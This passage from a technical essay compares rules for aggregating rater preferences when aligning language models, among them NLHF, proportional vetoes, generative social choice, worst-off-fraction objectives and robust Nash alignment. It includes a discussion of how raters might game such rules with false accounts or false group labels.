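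The guarantee also requires weights that don't depend on what raters report. Equal weights for individuals and weights for verified demographic groups both meet this condition. Equal weights for inferred clusters do not, because raters' answers determine which cluster they join and therefore how likely the system is to pick them.

### False accounts, false labels and false clusters

Besides misreporting their preferences, people can try to change the list of parties. The next table shows the evidence for each kind of manipulation. "Inference" means the claim follows from how the rules work, not from an experiment.

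| Party | Manipulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | Misstating preferences | Proved for two training methods |
| Individual rater | Opening several accounts | Inference |
| Demographic group | Misstating preferences as a group | Proved for two uniform groups |
| Demographic group | Overstating the group's size | Tested with reward models as the groups |
| Demographic group | Claiming a false label | Inference |
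| Preference cluster | Changing answers to join another cluster | Inference; related simulations |
| Preference cluster | Coordinating to create a cluster | Inference; related simulations |

If every rater is a player, the most obvious way to manipulate the result is to create false accounts. The 40 raters who prefer B need only 21 duplicates to outnumber the other 60. Under max-min, a single false account with an unusual preference can change the policy.

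It is harder for raters to change their demographic group, but they may still be able to misreport it. Raters often state their own age, religion or gender in a survey, and face no penalty for a false answer. They gain most by falsely claiming to belong to a small group with a high weight. A developer can check someone's country fairly easily, but checking their religion or sexual orientation would be intrusive.

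Raters can change cluster by changing their answers. Suppose the clusters are the 60 raters who prefer A, the group of 25 and the group of 15, all weighted equally. Sixteen of the 60 copy the smallest cluster's answers about formatting and other subjects but still choose A over B. If the algorithm places them in that cluster, 16 of its members favour A and 15 favour B. A's win rate in the pooled kernel rises from 0.33 to 0.51, and its probability under NLHF at β = 0.1 rises from 0.16 to 0.51. If clusters were weighted by their share of the population, the move would not affect either figure.

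Raters who coordinate could also create a cluster. Suppose the 40 who prefer B all like bullet points, but 15 of them agree to pretend they don't. If the algorithm then finds three equally weighted clusters instead of two, A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.16, although everyone answered honestly about A and B.

Clusters offer some protection against a lone liar, who is unlikely to get a separate cluster. But organised liars may need fewer people to get one than a sincere minority does, because people following a script answer more consistently than sincere raters. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters, BIC created a cluster for a minority of 37 if each member improved the log-likelihood by 2. If each scripted rater improved it by 6, 13 would be enough.

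In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users rate explanatory notes on other people's posts. An algorithm uses the ratings to estimate each note's helpfulness, each rater's general tendency to approve, and the position of notes and raters on a scale of opinion. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates honest and manipulative raters and concludes that the system is vulnerable. This makes manipulation of inferred clusters more plausible, but Community Notes places people on a continuous scale and doesn't give clusters their own weights.

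Under equal-party weights, a faction can gain influence by splitting into several clusters but not by adding duplicate accounts to an existing one, whereas population-share weights remove the gain from splitting but make duplicate accounts worthwhile. To prevent splitting under equal-party weights, a developer could assign clusters using answers that raters gave before they knew the rule, but this would work only until the next round of data collection.

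## Rules that do not need a fixed list of players

A developer can avoid choosing a partition by using a rule that protects every sufficiently large group of raters, whoever belongs to it. If a rule protects any 40 people who agree, it protects the 40 who prefer B in the example of the 100 raters, and no algorithm has to find them first. The developer can also avoid choosing a partition by using a policy that does acceptably well for every population that could have produced the data. Both approaches usually still require the developer to set a number, such as a minimum group size or a margin of error.

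### Vetoes in proportion to size

The proportional veto core, a concept from voting theory, lets every coalition of raters veto a share of the options equal to its share of the population. A coalition of 60 per cent therefore blocks an outcome if all its members prefer the same 40 per cent of the options to that outcome. The core consists of the outcomes that no coalition can block. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) presents vetoes as a natural choice when protecting minorities matters more than following the majority.

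*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the idea to policies. There are infinitely many policies, so it measures a set of them by volume. In the example of the 100 raters, a policy is the probability p of answering A, so volume is length on the line from 0 to 1. The 60 raters who prefer A can block a policy if at least 40 per cent of policies are better for them. They can therefore block p = 0.50, since half of all policies are better for them. The 40 who prefer B need 60 per cent, so they can block p = 0.70, since 70 per cent of policies are better for them. Only p = 0.60 can't be blocked by either group. The split over bullet points doesn't matter, because the 25 and the 15 can still act together against A.

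The algorithm finds a policy in the core by having raters take turns removing policies. Each rater removes 1/n of the original volume, starting with the remaining policies they like least, and the algorithm then picks the policy with the highest total utility from those left. Here the 60 remove everything below 0.60 and the 40 remove everything above it. The core depends only on how each rater orders the policies, so it avoids the arbitrary zero points and scales that affect max-min with inferred rewards.

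The algorithm does depend on the list of responses. Suppose the developer adds a response D that nobody wants. The algorithm then gives A a probability of 0.37 if the 60 take their turns first and 0.77 if they go last. Whoever goes first wastes vetoes on policies that often answer D and that the others would have removed anyway. Ianovski and Kondratev give a selection method that treats all voters alike, but it is for a finite list of candidates. The developer also needs every rater's full reward function and has to estimate volumes in a space with one dimension for each possible response, which is impractical for a language model.

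Alamdari and colleagues also propose quantile fairness. For each rater, this rule measures the fraction of all policies that the rater likes no better than the chosen one, and it makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. They prove that every rater's fraction can be at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. In a simulation with five agents who each cared about a different warehouse, the rule produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means perfect equality, compared with 0.29 for max-min and 0.44 for the sum of rewards. But it does not account for the size of coalitions, so it gives A 0.50 in the 100-rater example.

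Nash bargaining between individuals also guarantees a policy in the core, meaning that no coalition could make all its members better off by taking its proportional share of the probability and using it as it likes. The 40 could put 40 per cent of the probability on B, so a policy in the core gives B at least that much. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests this on simulated agents. In those tests, no coalition could block the Nash policy, while the policy with the highest total utility became easy to block as preferences grew more polarised.

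### A slate of statements

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, protect groups by producing several texts instead of one. Their process summarises the opinions of n people in a slate of k statements and matches about n/k people to each. It guarantees balanced justified representation, which covers every group of at least n/k people. If some statement would be worth at least θ to every member, at least one member must be matched to a statement worth at least θ to them.

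With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who agree on a statement qualify. A group of 15 does not qualify unless the slate grows to seven statements. The number of statements, k, still determines how large a group must be to count, as the number of clusters can, but a developer can explain "any fifth of the participants" much more easily than a threshold from an information criterion.

The guarantee holds even if one of the 20 gets a perfect statement and the other 19 get one they reject. A stronger version would require that no qualifying group could find a statement that all its members prefer to the ones they were given, but Fish and colleagues show that this can be impossible to satisfy.

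To build the slate, the process looks at the 20 people who rate each statement highest and picks the statement whose lowest rating in that group is greatest. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats. The proof assumes a language model that predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In a study of US residents' views on abortion, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was also poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used k-means and a nearest-neighbour method for that step. The practical version therefore uses clustering, but only to suggest candidate statements.

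A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. If each predicted rating can be wrong by up to one point, a group's guaranteed rating falls by two points, even if the generated statements are the best available.

Fish and colleagues showed the five statements to a new sample of 100 people and matched each person to one of them. Of the 100, 84 felt their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. In 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described the method as the only one so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

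Large populations are harder because a prompt can't hold everyone's opinions. If the model can consider only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the population. If preferences have limited complexity, random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. But it grows with k⁴, where k is the size of the slate, so doubling the slate requires samples at least 16 times as large.

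### Several responses for each user

A chatbot can also generate k responses and let each user pick a favourite. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that the best achievable guarantee is a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any model that gives one response. That is 50 per cent with one response, 75 with three and 83 with five. A model that meets the guarantee must include any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best, so this fraction replaces a list of groups.

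NLHF can gain very little from extra samples. Without the KL penalty, it always answers A in the 100-rater example, so five samples are five copies of A, and the 40 raters who prefer B never get it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that, for some populations, NLHF's guaranteed win rate stays arbitrarily close to one half however many samples it draws.

The proposed alternative is the game with k + 1 policies mentioned earlier, in which each policy tries to produce a response that the user prefers to all k others. With k = 5 and the 100 raters, the symmetric equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.52. Five samples then include A 97 per cent of the time and B 96 per cent. These probabilities are nearly equal even though the camps differ in size, because a second copy of A adds nothing for any rater.

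This game needs more information than NLHF because its payoff depends on how often one person prefers a response to several others at once. The middle-B and middle-C populations have the same kernel, but everyone in the first prefers at least one of A and C to B, while only half of the second does. Developers would need richer data or extra assumptions, as they do to identify clusters.

Users may not want to read five answers, and an automatic selector would have to predict each person's taste from a few clicks, which is difficult. If a developer trains for five responses but shows only one, the guarantee falls to 1/6, below NLHF's 1/2. There are no language-model experiments yet. Users can at least see the choice of k and tell whether the extra answers are useful.

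### Bounding the population from pairwise data

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to represent people proportionally using only anonymous pairwise comparisons. They group raters by favourite response, but without working out who belongs to which group. A rater whose favourite is y chooses y over every rival, so the share of such raters can't exceed y's lowest win rate:

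u(y) = the smallest P(y, y') over all rivals y'.

The policy makes each response's probability proportional to this upper bound:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

The next table applies the rule to the five people and their colours, with no KL penalty.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like it best | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Lowest win rate, u | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| RLHF policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
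| NLHF policy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional policy | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The bounds happen to equal the true shares here. In the middle-B population, every win rate is one half, so the rule gives each response a third, although half the raters like A best and the other half like C best. A and C therefore get two thirds of their proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method using only pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of that share for every population. With three responses, this limit is also two thirds.

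They prove that the rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** every response gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of raters who like it best.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting.

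Of the four axioms, RLHF satisfies only monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, and NLHF satisfies only Pareto efficiency. Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but it requires raters' favourites, which pairwise data don't reveal. No rule can both achieve proportional alignment and always choose a Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the policy from one goal to the other.

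One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each method's score was the lowest ratio, across the films, of the probability it gave a film to that film's share of first choices, so 1 is perfect proportionality. The rule scored 0.49, and RLHF and NLHF both scored 0. However, the rule's win rate against a film chosen at random was 60 per cent, compared with 78 for RLHF and 77 for NLHF. Misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and about 0.1 under a version of the rule tilted slightly towards popular films.

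The results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, and compared the rule with DPO but not with NLHF. On questions about favourite colours, proportionality was 0.09, against 0.00 for DPO, and the win rate fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On general prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, proportionality for expertise was 0.14, against 0.13 for DPO, and for style it was 0.50, against 0.38. The win rate barely fell. Training takes about as much compute as RLHF.

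The basic rule does not require the developer to partition the raters by choosing a number of clusters or a minimum group size, but its result depends on how the developer counts responses. Suppose the list contains ten rewordings of A, and raters choose among them at random. Each rewording has a lowest win rate of 0.5, so B's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.07. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce such near-duplicates. The developer therefore has to decide which responses count as the same. NLHF without the penalty avoids this problem, because maximal lotteries satisfy composition-consistency.

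### The worst-off fraction

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to protect unlabelled minorities. The developer sets a minimum group share α and trains the model to minimise the worst average loss that any group of that size could have. This needs no labels, because the worst possible group is the fraction α of people with the highest losses. The paper's objective is a smoother upper bound on this loss.

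The same idea works with utilities, by maximising the average utility of the worst-off fraction α. This is max-min over individuals when α covers one person, and it maximises average utility over everyone when α is 1. In the 100-rater example, the rule gives A a probability of 0.50 when α is below 80 per cent and always chooses A when α is above it. The switch comes at twice the minority's share because the worst-off 80 per cent contains 40 raters from each side. One dissenter among 100 therefore has no influence once α exceeds 2 per cent.

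A minimum share is easier to defend than max-min over named groups because it covers groups the developer never thought of, and because people can debate whether the threshold α should be 5 or 20 per cent. But like max-min, the rule needs utilities that are comparable between people, and a small change in α can change the policy abruptly.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that later work has brought robust optimisation to reward models and DPO. Focusing on the comparisons with the highest DPO loss would be risky, because mistakes have high losses too. Suppose every rater prefers A but picks B by mistake in 10 per cent of comparisons. Once the model favours A, the 20 per cent of comparisons with the highest losses contain all the mistakes and an equal number of correct choices. The objective then treats A and B as tied, so the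 model learns nothing. Averaging each rater's losses before choosing the worst-off raters reduces the problem, but it requires rater identifiers and enough comparisons from each person.

### Uncertainty about the kernel

Ahmed and colleagues keep NLHF's pooled kernel but allow for errors in it. Let P* be the estimated win rate for a pair of responses and P a possible true one. Their uncertainty set contains every kernel for which

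sum over all pairs of [P log(P/P*) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − P*))] ≤ ρ.

Each term is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, and ρ is the radius of the set. This radius limits the errors across all pairs jointly, so a large error in one win rate leaves less room for errors in others. The method looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent and any kernel in the set, with the usual KL penalties.

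In the 100-rater example, changing A's win rate from 0.60 to 0.50 requires a budget ρ of 0.020. If ρ is smaller than that and there is no KL penalty, the policy still always chooses A. If ρ is 0.05, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.75, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.81.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a developer could derive ρ from the amount of data. For one pair with 100 independent comparisons, 95 per cent confidence corresponds to a radius of about 0.019. A radius chosen this way is easy to defend as an allowance for sampling error, but it doesn't protect minorities, because ρ shrinks as data accumulate and the 40 raters lose again. They also suggest using the set to represent differences between annotator populations, with experts or users choosing the radius. That choice is much harder to defend, since few people could explain why a population should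 have a radius of 0.05 and not 0.02.

Ahmed and colleagues make the calculation manageable by replacing the problem with a game between four players, none of which is a rater: the policy, its opponent, the kernel, and a multiplier that enforces the budget. Under the paper's conditions, the solution is close to the best robust policy for a fixed list of responses. The bound on the number of training steps grows at least as fast as 1/ρ³ as the radius ρ shrinks. The version for language models has no such guarantee.

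On 60 artificial prompts with three responses each, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than ordinary NLHF on every prompt when the test and training radius were the same. But an overly cautious policy, trained at a radius of 0.4, did worse than NLHF on every prompt when the test radius was 0.05.

A second test used three artificial annotator groups that preferred different continuations of film reviews. With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, the robust policy beat NLHF under at least 77 per cent of the group mixtures tried, at every radius tested. In a summarisation task, language-model judges that were not used in training preferred the robust policy's summaries 58 to 73 per cent of the time in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was a tie. These results suggest that the method still works when the judge changes, but no human raters took part.

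### What noisy raters do to each rule

The next table gives the probability of A for two populations from earlier examples, with no KL penalty. In the consistent population, 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. In the noisy population, all 100 prefer A but choose it only 70 per cent of the time, so after five comparisons each, about 16 appear to prefer B.

| Rule | Consistent population | Noisy population |
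|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robust Nash, ρ = 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Proportional veto core | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Worst-off 20 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max-min over individuals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

NLHF is least affected by noise but gives the real minority nothing. The veto core treats the 16 misjudged raters as a minority of 16 per cent, a much smaller error than max-min's. More comparisons from each rater would correct the errors of the veto core, the worst-fraction rule and max-min. Population-proportional alignment would stay at 0.70 however much data the developer collected, because it uses only the pooled win rate and counts every choice of B as coming from someone who prefers B.
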